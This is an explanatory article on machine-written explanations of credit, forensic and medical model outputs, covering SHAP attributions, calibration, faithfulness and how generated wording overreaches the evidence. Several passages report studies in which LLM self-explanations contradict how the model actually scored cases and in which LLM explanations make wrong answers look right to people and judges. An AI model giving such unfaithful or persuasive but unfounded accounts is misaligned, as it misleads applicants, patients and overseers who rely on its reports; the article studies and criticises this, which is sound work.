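# Automatically generated explanations in high-stakes reports and the risk of persuasive but unfounded reasoning

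## From a model's score to a written explanation

A generated explanation is machine-written text that gives reasons for a statistical model's output. For example, a lender's software may estimate an applicant's chance of default at 18%, and a second program then writes a paragraph explaining that figure to a loan officer or the applicant. People used to write such paragraphs, or a program picked them from a list of stock phrases. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained to produce text, now write them in seconds. Their prose reads equally well whether the evidence behind it is strong, weak or missing, which is a problem in a file that bears on a loan, a diagnosis or a criminal charge.

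The process usually starts with data, such as an applicant's income, debts and time in the current job. A statistical model turns the data into a score for each case, usually a probability. An attribution method then assigns each input a number for how far it raised or lowered the score. Finally, a human or machine writer turns those numbers into sentences. Information is lost along the way. A score alone does not show which inputs mattered, and a table of attributions does not show whether the model is any good. The text usually keeps only three or four attributions out of dozens. Some systems write the text without computing attributions, and their output looks much the same.

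The chain is easiest to find in lending. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that institutions are experimenting with LLMs that turn attributions and policy rules into text for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes tools that score a corporate borrower and tools that help draft the credit memorandum, the document that goes to the bank's credit committee; a single vendor's platform may do both. In *Major European bank transforms credit analysis with Moody’s agentic solutions*, Moody's, the vendor, reports a trial of its memo-drafting software at an unnamed bank with about 14 million customers. That software compiles a memo from ratings, research and company filings rather than explaining a score.

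In forensic work, model scores reached court before machine-written prose did. STRmix and TrueAllele interpret DNA mixtures from several people. *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze, 2026) recounts how a US federal appeals court, in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), admitted STRmix evidence that a lower court had excluded. It also reports that LLMs have begun to be used in drafting digital forensic reports, which deal with phones, computers and online accounts. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using LLMs to sort messages and financial records and link them into one account of events. In radiology, researchers have proposed systems that identify a finding in a scan and then draft a report from it.

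### Scores, calibration and the weight of evidence

In an invented loan case, a lender's applicants default 10% of the time on average. The model gives one applicant an 18% probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. How far the 18% can be trusted depends on the model's calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If the model is calibrated, 18 of every 100 applicants with this score default and 82 repay. The refusal may still be sound business, since one default can cost a lender more than it earns on several good loans. But the applicant would probably have repaid, so a written explanation that presents them as a likely defaulter is wrong.

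A well-calibrated model can still be poor at telling people apart. If 10% of applicants default, a model that gave every applicant a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Real credit models do better, though often not by much. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, built two models on 39,239 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender; about 14% of the loans had gone bad. They measured performance with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.14 here for random guessing and 1 for a model that ranks every defaulter above every repayer. Their logistic regression reached 0.27, and XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, reached 0.38. An explanation of either model's score therefore explains a rather imprecise prediction.

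DNA software such as STRmix reports a different kind of number, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the use of that number:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a DNA result is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if a stranger did. The laboratory supplies only this ratio of 1,000, and someone else has to supply the prior odds, which are based on the other evidence. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, the posterior odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 1.

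A credit score, by contrast, is already a posterior probability, which includes the lender's usual default rate. Bayes' rule can separate that rate from the evidence in the applicant's file. The invented applicant's odds of default rise from 0.111 (a 10% default rate) to 0.219 (the 18% score), so the file as a whole has a likelihood ratio of about 2. If the model is calibrated, a score like this is about twice as common among defaulters as among repayers. That is weak evidence of default, although 18% against a limit of 15% can sound like a clear fail.

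### How SHAP divides a score among the inputs

The attribution method that recurs throughout this literature is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP divides the gap between a case's score and the average score among the inputs. With φ₀ for the average (the base value) and φ₁ to φ_M for the attributions of the M inputs, the model's output for a case x is

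f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Credit modellers often write this sum in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, as the online textbook *SHAP in Practice* does. The invented case then looks like this:

| Input | Attribution | Running log-odds | Running probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (base value) | | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Eight months in the current job | +0.40 | −1.797 | 14.2% |
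| High card use | +0.35 | −1.447 | 19.0% |
| Recent move | +0.20 | −1.247 | 22.3% |
| Savings | −0.27 | −1.517 | 18.0% |

The attributions sum to +0.68. The case uses the log-odds of the average risk as the base value; in a real model, the average of the log-odds usually differs slightly from this. Reordering the table changes the percentage steps but not the attributions. Savings lowers the risk by 4.3 points when listed last, but would lower it by only 2.2 if listed first. A sentence such as "savings reduced the risk by four points" therefore depends on the order of the rows.

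To calculate the individual numbers, Lundberg and Lee start with none of the inputs known, so the expected output is the base value. They then reveal the inputs one at a time and record how the expected output changes. Because each change can depend on which inputs are already known, SHAP averages it over every possible order. Suppose the short time in the job alone would add 0.25 and high card use alone 0.20, but the two together add 0.75 because the model treats the combination as worse than its parts. The short time in the job then adds 0.25 if it comes before card use and 0.55 if it comes after, which averages to the 0.40 in the table. Card use gets the average of 0.50 and 0.20, which is 0.35.

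So the 0.40 includes half of an interaction effect that neither input produces alone. Subtracting it from the total also doesn't give the score the model would produce without the job information. The subtraction suggests a risk of 12.8%, but hiding that input would lower the log-odds by 0.55 and bring the risk to 11.2%.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the attributions sum to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof still leaves choices open. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the attributions depend on the reference, meaning whom the applicant is compared with, and on what it means for an input to be absent. An analyst can fill in a hidden job tenure with values from all applicants,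 or only from applicants who resemble this one in the inputs already revealed. The two procedures give the same result in general only if the inputs are independent, and income, debts and card use plainly are not.

Sarpong and Commey also warn that most attributions describe associations and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. A loan study by AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, contains an example. In their LightGBM model, another sum of decision trees, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment. The lender's own risk grade, also an input, may have already accounted for the risk that a high rate signals. Whatever the reason, an explanation sent to a borrower should not say that a higher rate makes a loan easier to repay.

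### Four ways of producing the text

The simplest way to produce the explanation is with a fixed template. A programmer writes a sentence for each input in advance, and the software prints the sentences for the inputs with the largest upward attributions. In the invented case, those inputs are the job, the card use and the move. Because the software selects sentences using only the ranking, it cannot add a reason of its own, and its errors come from clumsy wording or bad attributions.

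Templates go back to the expert systems of the 1970s. Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a system with several hundred if-then rules, to advise on bacterial infections. When a doctor typed "why", it printed an English version of the rule it was applying, so the explanation was a direct readout of the computation. A model made of hundreds of trees has no single rule to print, so people began using attributions. Narrators came later because many people find tables of attributions hard to read.

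An LLM that narrates attributions receives only the information its developers put in the prompt. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4o the inputs with the largest contributions, each with its value and SHAP number, plus a line on what the model predicts and a few sample narratives to imitate. In the paper's house-price example, the LLM describes a contribution of 16,382.07 from 2,090 square feet of living space as an increase of roughly $16,400. The example prompt contains no predicted price, base value or error rate, so the LLM could mention them only by guessing.

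In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) give GPT-4 a description of the dataset, the predicted class, and the value and SHAP number of every input. They ask it for a plausible, fluent story about why the classifier could have made the prediction, within a length limit, using only the most important inputs and ending with a summary. They chose the summary and the length limit partly because these can make a narrative more persuasive, and over 90% of the lay readers they surveyed found the stories convincing. The prompt also includes whether the prediction was correct, which a lender cannot know when writing to an applicant.

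Even when the table of attributions is correct, what the reader learns depends on which ones the explanation includes. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an illustrative case of a refused application, with attributions of −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.10 for length of employment. The written explanation mentions only the credit score, so the applicant never learns that their length of employment counted in their favour.

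Copying a credit model's ranking of inputs correctly seems to be easy for LLMs. Geng and colleagues gave three LLMs (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) the full ranking for 500 applicants under each of their two credit models. In 3,000 replies they found one error, which gave the period for a delinquency count as "2 months" instead of "2 years". However, the replies were ranked lists, so the test does not cover LLMs turning the ranking into prose that includes causes and directions.

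The same researchers then withheld the ranking. They gave the LLMs the applicant's data, the predicted probability and the actual outcome, and asked them to name the four inputs that mattered most. On average, their picks for XGBoost matched between 10% and 23% of SHAP's top four, while picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match 17%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to 20–38%. Newer LLMs might guess better, but they would still be guessing from what usually matters in lending, because the prompt doesn't show how XGBoost weighed this applicant's data. Martens and colleagues use a separate name, LLMstories, for narratives written without attributions, but a reader who sees only the finished paragraph doesn't get that label.

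With images, developers can instead train a text generator alongside the classifier. For example, one network scores a chest X-ray for pneumonia. A second takes the first network's internal representation of the image, often together with the predicted label, and learns to reproduce the sentences that radiologists wrote about similar images. This generator has more information than a table would provide, because it works from the same intermediate numbers as the score. But its training rewards resemblance to human reports. If radiologists tend to mention a shadow in the lower lung when they diagnose pneumonia, the generator can learn to produce that phrase whenever the score is high, whether or not the classifier relied on that part of the image.

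The remaining option is to have one LLM make the prediction and explain it, which yields a self-explanation. AlMarri and colleagues gave three small open models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B) 21 facts about each LendingClub loan and asked for a probability of repayment and a brief explanation in the same reply. Given one repaid and one defaulted loan, the LLMs ranked the repaid one as safer 61% to 67% of the time, compared with 73% for LightGBM. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports that the best of three similar models scored 64% on the same measure across bankruptcy, loan and licence-expiry data.

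The reply format placed the probability before the explanation. An LLM writes from left to right, so the explanation cannot have influenced the probability. When writing the explanation, the LLM can draw on the applicant's data, the probability it gave and the traces of its earlier computation, but nothing in the prompt ensures that the explanation reflects that computation.

AlMarri and colleagues checked by calculating SHAP values for the LLMs themselves, replacing inputs with typical values and querying again, about 440 times per loan for 250 loans. When asked a general question about the ratio of debt to income, Gemma-2-9B answered that it lowers the chance of repayment. But its SHAP values showed that high ratios raised the probability of repayment it assigned. The study is weak evidence of how often such mismatches occur, because this is a single input, the question was about loans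 in general, and each SHAP estimate rests on only four orderings. Gemma's answer about debt was the standard textbook one, which it could have given without any reference to how it had scored the loans.

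## What makes an explanation unfounded

Whether an explanation is unfounded depends on what it is supposed to explain. Gemma-2-9B's answer about debt wrongly described how the model scores loans, although it agreed with the textbook view of lending. It would mislead a loan officer who wanted to understand the software but do little harm to one who wanted to know whether heavy debts are a bad sign.

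### Three links from the text to the world

When an LLM narrates attributions, its explanation can be unfounded in three ways, each of which can occur without the others. The text may misstate the attributions, the attributions may misrepresent what the predictive model computed, or the predictive model's output may be wrong about the applicant.

An explanation can be unfounded because the writer misreports the attribution table, for example by reversing a direction or inventing an input. Geng and colleagues' one error, "2 months" for "2 years", was of this kind. These errors are the easiest to catch because anyone with the table can compare it with the text.

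An attribution is unfounded when its numbers don't match what the model computes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can closely reproduce the scores of a tool that doesn't, and Rudin thinks COMPAS may well be such a tool.

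The link from model to world fails when the model's score is a poor guide to the case. Huang and Grote (2026) describe the usual causes in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Developers estimate a model's reliability from its errors on test cases, which works if there are enough test cases and new cases come from the same population. But the population may change, or the model may rely on something that merely accompanied the outcome in the training data. Developers may also have trained the model to predict a stand-in for what they care about. For example, if a hospital uses future costs as a measure of medical need, patients who went without treatment they needed will look healthy.

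Checking one link doesn't verify the others. The LLMs that accurately copied Geng and colleagues' rankings were still describing imprecise credit models. A self-explanation has no table between the text and the model, so the text has to match the model directly, and nobody can check that by comparing two documents.

### Explaining an output and justifying a belief

In the invented loan case, it is true that "the model gave you 18% mainly because you have been in your job for eight months," but this describes the software, not the applicant. Telling the applicant "you will probably default" would be false, because most applicants with that score repay.

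*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes justification from explanation by purpose. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, and these need not be the reasons that produced it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, imagine a manager who cites lack of budget when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about their own role. If the budget is in fact short, the justification is a good one. But it doesn't help predict what the manager will do, because they would reject the proposal even if there were enough money.

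Huang and Grote hold that believing a model's score is justified mainly by the model's track record over many cases, which experts can measure without understanding how the model works. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) also accepts that a reliable model's output can justify a belief, but warns that a good record can be meaningless. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its output has nothing to do with the disease. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a good record is not enough in settings such as diagnosis, because if a doctor cannot say why the model favoured one decision over another, there is reasonable doubt whether the decision is justified.

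These positions differ less than they seem to. A track record describes the average case, and a doctor has reason to ask for more when a particular patient may not be average. But the typical generated paragraph doesn't include the track record either. The example prompt for Explingo contained no error rate, so Explingo's narratives could explain an output without giving anyone grounds to believe it.

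### Definitions and hard cases

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. People can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it will fail for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or type of case.

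Neither quality covers whether the reasons given are good reasons to believe something about the applicant or patient. This third quality, evidential support, is how far the available evidence justifies what the explanation says about the case. It depends on the file, scan or laboratory result, not on what happened inside the model.

Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine and not the state of the patient. An explanation that reported this would be highly faithful to the model but would give almost no support to a diagnosis. It would still be useful, because a radiologist would find it absurd and notice the fault, which a smooth paragraph about a shadow in the lung would have hidden.

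An explanation can be unfounded even when every reason in it is true. Suppose a report concludes that a patient has pneumonia because pneumonia causes fever and cough and the patient has both. The patient actually has influenza. A fact-checker who checked each reason would find nothing false. But if 80% of pneumonia patients and 70% of influenza patients have both symptoms, the likelihood ratio between the two diagnoses is only 1.14, so the symptoms hardly favour pneumonia over influenza.

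An explanation can be unfounded even when its conclusion is right. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) studies LLM verifiers that receive an answer, the evidence for it and a corrupted explanation. The verifier can often recover the right answer from the evidence and still reasonably reject the answer and explanation together as unsupported. The paper counts that rejection as an error only when the user wanted only the answer. In a lending file, the explanation usually matters too. If a lender rightly refuses a borrower but gives an invented reason, the borrower may spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

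**An explanation can be unfounded because it presents a correct attribution as a cause.** In the invented case, eight months in the job added 0.40 to the log-odds. "Your short time in the job raised your score" reports that correctly, but the attribution doesn't support "Your short time in the job makes you more likely to default." That claim needs evidence about how this person's finances would differ if they had been in the job longer. The model may be using job tenure as a marker for something else, such as age.

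### The argument from indiscriminate reasons

The main worry about generated explanations can be put as a short argument:

1. Readers treat good reasons as evidence that a conclusion is right.
2. A text generator can write reasons that seem good for right and wrong conclusions alike.
3. So the presence of good-seeming reasons says little about which conclusions are right, and readers who rely on it will be too confident.

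Convincing text is weak evidence that an output is right if it accompanies wrong outputs almost as often as right ones. Suppose it accompanies 95% of a model's right outputs and 90% of its wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If the model is right 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the text raises the odds that an output is right from 4 to about 4.2, which raises the probability from 80% to 81%. A reader who treats the same text as strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5, will put the probability at 95%.

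An unconvincing explanation is more informative in this example. It accompanies 5% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, so it halves the odds that the output is right and lowers the probability to 67%. But only 6% of outputs have one, and a reader who rejected all of those outputs would still accept nine out of ten wrong ones.

An LLM's explanation is one more output, text in the form of a justification, as *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had LLMs explain answers they were given and found that the explanations could make wrong answers look right to both people and LLM judges. The LLMs reframed the question, expressed more confidence and selected evidence that suited the answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) also found that one-sided LLM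 arguments led people to rate wrong answers as more plausible. Wrong answers seem easier to detect from human explanations. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), people who had answered wrongly tended to offer only commentary, while LLMs that had answered wrongly tended to produce a full argument, the most developed type of explanation in the study's scheme.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning LLM, to hard entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics. Half the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

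| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Arguments for the answer made people accept more of both the correct and incorrect answers, which fits the reasoning above. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. Their figures suggest the explanations were slightly informative, since the ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.28, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgments and the rise could easily be chance. The ratios also depend on what readers could tell from the answer itself, so they don't measure the evidence in the explanation alone.

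### Objections to the premises

One objection is that better explanations do tend to accompany correct answers. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons and give a short reason for each label. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the words of the reason alone whether the label was right. It reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Reasons for wrong labels were five times more likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could".

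This is an exception to the second premise, though probably a smaller one than the score suggests. Ahtisham and colleagues split 30,300 labels at random into training and test sets, so reasons that different LLMs gave for the same remark could end up in both. The classifier also learned from about 24,000 examples marked right or wrong, while an applicant has only one letter. A developer who asks for confident, fluent prose may remove the hedges that marked the errors.

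The finding is also about self-explanations. An LLM that explains another model's score did not compute that score, so its wording can't reflect uncertainty from the computation. At most, it might use general knowledge to detect an odd value in the prompt.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) reports a related pattern for DeepSeek-R1 on film reviews, news items and short descriptions of subjects such as companies and albums. Compared with explanations of wrong answers, explanations of right answers mentioned more of the words that a separate, simple classifier counted in favour of the answer, and fewer of those it counted against. Some of this difference is to be expected however the LLM produces its explanations. If it labels a glowing review as negative, most of the strong words in the review count against that label, and any explanation that quotes the review is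 likely to include a few. Even so, quoted words that count against the answer are a usable warning that it may be wrong.

Another objection, to the first premise, is that readers may check the reasons instead of trusting how they sound. Some readers can, such as a loan officer who opens the file to see whether the applicant has been in the job for eight months. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of cases correctly with no explanation and 77% with arguments for the answer, so the arguments didn't help those who could check. People who said they could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 51% with one, where guessing would give 50%. Checking that the facts are true also doesn't establish that they support the conclusion, as the pneumonia example shows.

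Finally, unfaithful text may still point to evidence that a reader can use. If a credit memo mentions two missed payments and the bank statements show them, the missed payments matter whether or not the model took them into account. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting is entirely unfaithful, but users would make better decisions with it because it looks sensible only when the output is right. Since an unfaithful explanation can be useful in this way, better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. The argument applies most fully to someone who has only the text, such as a refused applicant who can't see how other applicants fared.

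### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop trying to explain black boxes, which are models that are secret or too complicated to follow, and instead use models that a person can read.

Rudin's core argument is that an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and its users don't know which. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes one case in ten. Even a correct explanation may contain too little information to be useful. Rudin shows a heat map of the image regions that led a classifier to label a photograph "Siberian husky", next to the map for the label "transverse flute" on the same photograph. As in the argument from indiscriminate reasons, the two maps look essentially the same, so they give no reason to prefer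 one label to the other.

Rudin's other objections are practical. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge who can't see how it calculates its score has to guess how much to add. It also requires more than 130 entries, and Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half the forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%.

Rudin contrasts this with a rule list that the CORELS learning algorithm produced from Florida data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS on that data. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever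 a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform.

The claim about accuracy isn't guaranteed to hold. On the LendingClub loans, which are the sort of data Rudin has in mind, XGBoost clearly outperformed Geng and colleagues' logistic regression. She could reply that a plain logistic regression is not the best readable model available, and that analysts who can read a model find faults in the data and improve it. That reply would have to be tested on each dataset, which is a good reason for her weaker rule. Readability isn't guaranteed either. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites research in two areas of public policy where such models were not necessarily easier to explain than black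 boxes.

Hatherley and colleagues answer the dilemma by arguing that scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false, so an approximate explanation can also help a doctor predict how a system will behave. They cite an experiment in which heat-maps helped radiologists read chest X-rays more accurately. They add that human experts' stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgments, and that critics hold machines to a higher standard. This last point seems weaker, since it could equally be a reason to check the experts more. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) more modestly proposes refining and testing these explanations instead of abandoning them. Test results so far are mixed. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes an ongoing debate and many negative results.

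Rudin concedes that the "portable" fault would have been noticed with a readable model, or even with an explanation of the black box. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations could fail to reveal such shortcuts.

For generated text, Rudin's remedy fixes only the link from attribution to model. An LLM could still misstate the rule list, and the rule list could still be wrong about the defendant. But three rules can be put into words without an LLM, and doing so eliminates the risk that an LLM misstates them.

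### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) focus on the user rather than the model. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. An actionable explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. In their view, a self-explanation should be treated as an argument for someone to assess, not as a report of how the LLM reached its answer. For instance, an LLM could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

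This position is less radical than it first appears. Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability a complement to faithfulness and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that explanations of doubtful faithfulness can be highly actionable. Specifying the action removes part of the difficulty. A doctor deciding on the next test needs statements that are true of the patient and bear on the diagnosis, but does not need to know how the LLM works.

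A refused applicant who wants a different result next time needs a faithful explanation. Huang and Grote call this purpose recourse, and their example is a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. If a lender blames card debt for a refusal that the model based mainly on job tenure, the applicant may pay off the cards and be no closer to a loan. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs different information. Huang and Grote argue that statements such as "if your income had been higher" are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Someone whose file shows eight months in a job they have held for eight years needs to see that entry.

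Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest using LLMs to make faithful but technical attributions readable, and they cite work showing that a model's self-explanations can help predict its behaviour. But they warn that an LLM may distort correct attributions by leaving things out or adding causal claims, so they recommend restricted prompts, fixed output formats and a verification step. They have not tested the proposal. They suggest experiments that compare people's decisions with and without the explanations, measuring accuracy and harmful overrides as well as time and workload. Accuracy and harmful overrides matter because a persuasive text can lead people to act quickly on a wrong output.

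## How generated wording claims more than the evidence shows

An LLM asked to explain the refusal in the invented loan case might write, "Unstable employment and mounting card debt point to financial distress, making default likely." The sentence would pass a check against the attribution table, which lists both the short time in the job and the high card use as raising the score. But the sentence overreaches, meaning it claims more than the evidence justifies. Nothing in the file shows that the applicant is in financial distress, although an overreaching claim can turn out to be true.

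### The loan sentence, word by word

| Words | What the file contains | What the words add |
|---|---|---|
| "Unstable employment" | Eight months in the current job | A habit of losing or leaving jobs |
| "mounting" | One reading of card use | A rise over time |
| "card debt" | High card use | A balance the applicant isn't clearing |
| "point to financial distress" | No measure of distress | A condition behind both inputs |
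| "making" | Attributions, which describe the model | A cause of default in the applicant's life |
| "default likely" | An 18% probability of default | A probability that most readers would put above half |
| No mention | Savings, which lowered the score | The impression that everything in the file counts against the applicant |

Someone who has been in a job for eight months may have lost three jobs in two years, or may have left an employer of ten years for better pay. Someone with high card use may pay off the full balance every month. The generated sentence implies the worse reading in both cases, and each reading makes the other seem more plausible because both fit a story about someone in trouble.

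The savings lowered the log-odds by 0.27, more than the recent move raised them. The savings also count directly against the claim of financial distress, and a loan officer who knew about them might question that claim.

A version that stays within the evidence would read, "The model estimates an 18% chance of default, compared with 10% for the average applicant. Eight months in the current job, high card use and a recent move raised the estimate, and savings lowered it." This is less satisfying to read because it doesn't explain why a short time in a job should matter, while the original sentence offers an explanation without evidence for it.

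### From association to cause, and from measurement to trait

The word "making" turns an association into a cause. LLMs may do this so readily partly because of the text they learned from. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) notes that encyclopedia articles, question-and-answer forums and scientific papers often present evidence and then offer an explanation, so an LLM reproduces that pattern. In the paper's example, a car is hard to start in cold weather, and the LLM names the battery as the most likely reason, which is sensible because batteries often fail in the cold. Reasoning from an observation to whatever would best explain it is called abduction. An LLM often guesses in this way even where a person might say that they need more information, which the paper calls over-abduction. Such guesses will often be right in ordinary cases, so readers have little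 reason to become suspicious before they meet an unusual one.

LLMs can also assert motives that the evidence doesn't establish. If a loan file shows a change of address, a credit memo might state that the applicant moved to save on rent. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to explain a human decision needs evidence that connects the explanation to what actually produced the decision, and that distinguishes it from a story that merely makes the decision look reasonable. The change of address does neither, because it fits moving in with a partner equally well.

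When a loan memo describes an applicant with eight months in a job as "unstable", it presents a measurement as a trait. Similarly, a medical report can describe one high blood-pressure reading as "hypertension", which doctors normally diagnose from repeated readings, and a digital forensic report can give a phone's location as its owner's. The wording also stays in the record after the measurement is out of date. If the applicant keeps the job for another year, a lender who reads the old memo will still find the word "unstable".

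### What the text leaves out

Prompts such as Explingo's contain only the largest attributions, so inputs that weigh against the decision can be left out before the LLM writes anything. An applicant with one large reason for refusal and five small reasons against it could get an explanation that mentions only the large reason.

In Patil's comparison, explanations of wrong answers mentioned more of the contrary words than explanations of right answers did. A reader therefore can't treat the absence of contrary evidence in an explanation as a warning that the output is wrong, and has to check the file for any.

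Missing data are harder to notice because the table has no input for them. A credit file may show no late payments because the applicant paid every bill on time, or because the applicant arrived in the country last year and had no bills to pay. "No history of late payment" is accurate in both cases, but it counts much in the applicant's favor only in the first.

### From 18% to "likely"

An LLM can describe a modest probability as "likely" if its prompt contains only the predicted class, such as "default". It then has to choose how strongly to word the explanation without knowing whether the score was 18% or 80%. In the invented case, both scores would get the same label because the lender's limit is 15%. The size of the attributions is a better guide than the label. The attributions would have to add 2.197 to the log-odds to raise the average applicant's probability of default from 10% to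 50%. This applicant's add 0.68, less than a third of that. How readers interpret words such as "likely" is a separate problem, which verbal scales for evidence are meant to solve.

When one LLM both predicts and explains, the order can change the probability it gives. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that LLMs became more confident in their answers when they reasoned first, especially when the answer was wrong. The paper suggests that this happens because an LLM predicts each piece of text from the text before it, so a convincing argument for one option raises the probability of that option. If a credit LLM writes its reasons first, readers may take its high probability and its confident prose as two separate signs of risk, when the prose has partly produced the probability. AlMarri and colleagues avoided this by asking for the probability before the explanation.

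### Why added detail makes a story more believable

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general,

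P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and because the last term is at most 1, adding B can never make the whole more probable. But the description of Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so the added detail made the answer resemble her more.

Some critics reply that the students understood the question differently. "Bank teller", next to "bank teller and feminist", can suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the "bank teller" option, 57% still chose "bank teller and feminist". Later researchers found fewer errors when they asked how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. The effect therefore depends on the wording, but misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain all of it.

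Another of their experiments more closely resembles a credit memo. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario required an invasion as well. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

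The loan sentence has the same structure. The probability of default is 18%. The probability that job trouble and rising debt cause distress, which then leads to default, must be lower, because applicants also default when they fall ill, get divorced or take on a relative's debts. If a third of defaults among similar applicants happened the way the sentence describes, the full story would have a probability of 6%. Yet a loan officer may well find that story more convincing than the 18% figure alone.

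This argument applies to details that are guesses, not to details that someone has observed. If bank statements show that the card balance has doubled in six months, the probability of default given that fact may well be above 18%. In generated text, both kinds of detail look the same, so "mounting" could be based on six months of statements or on no evidence.

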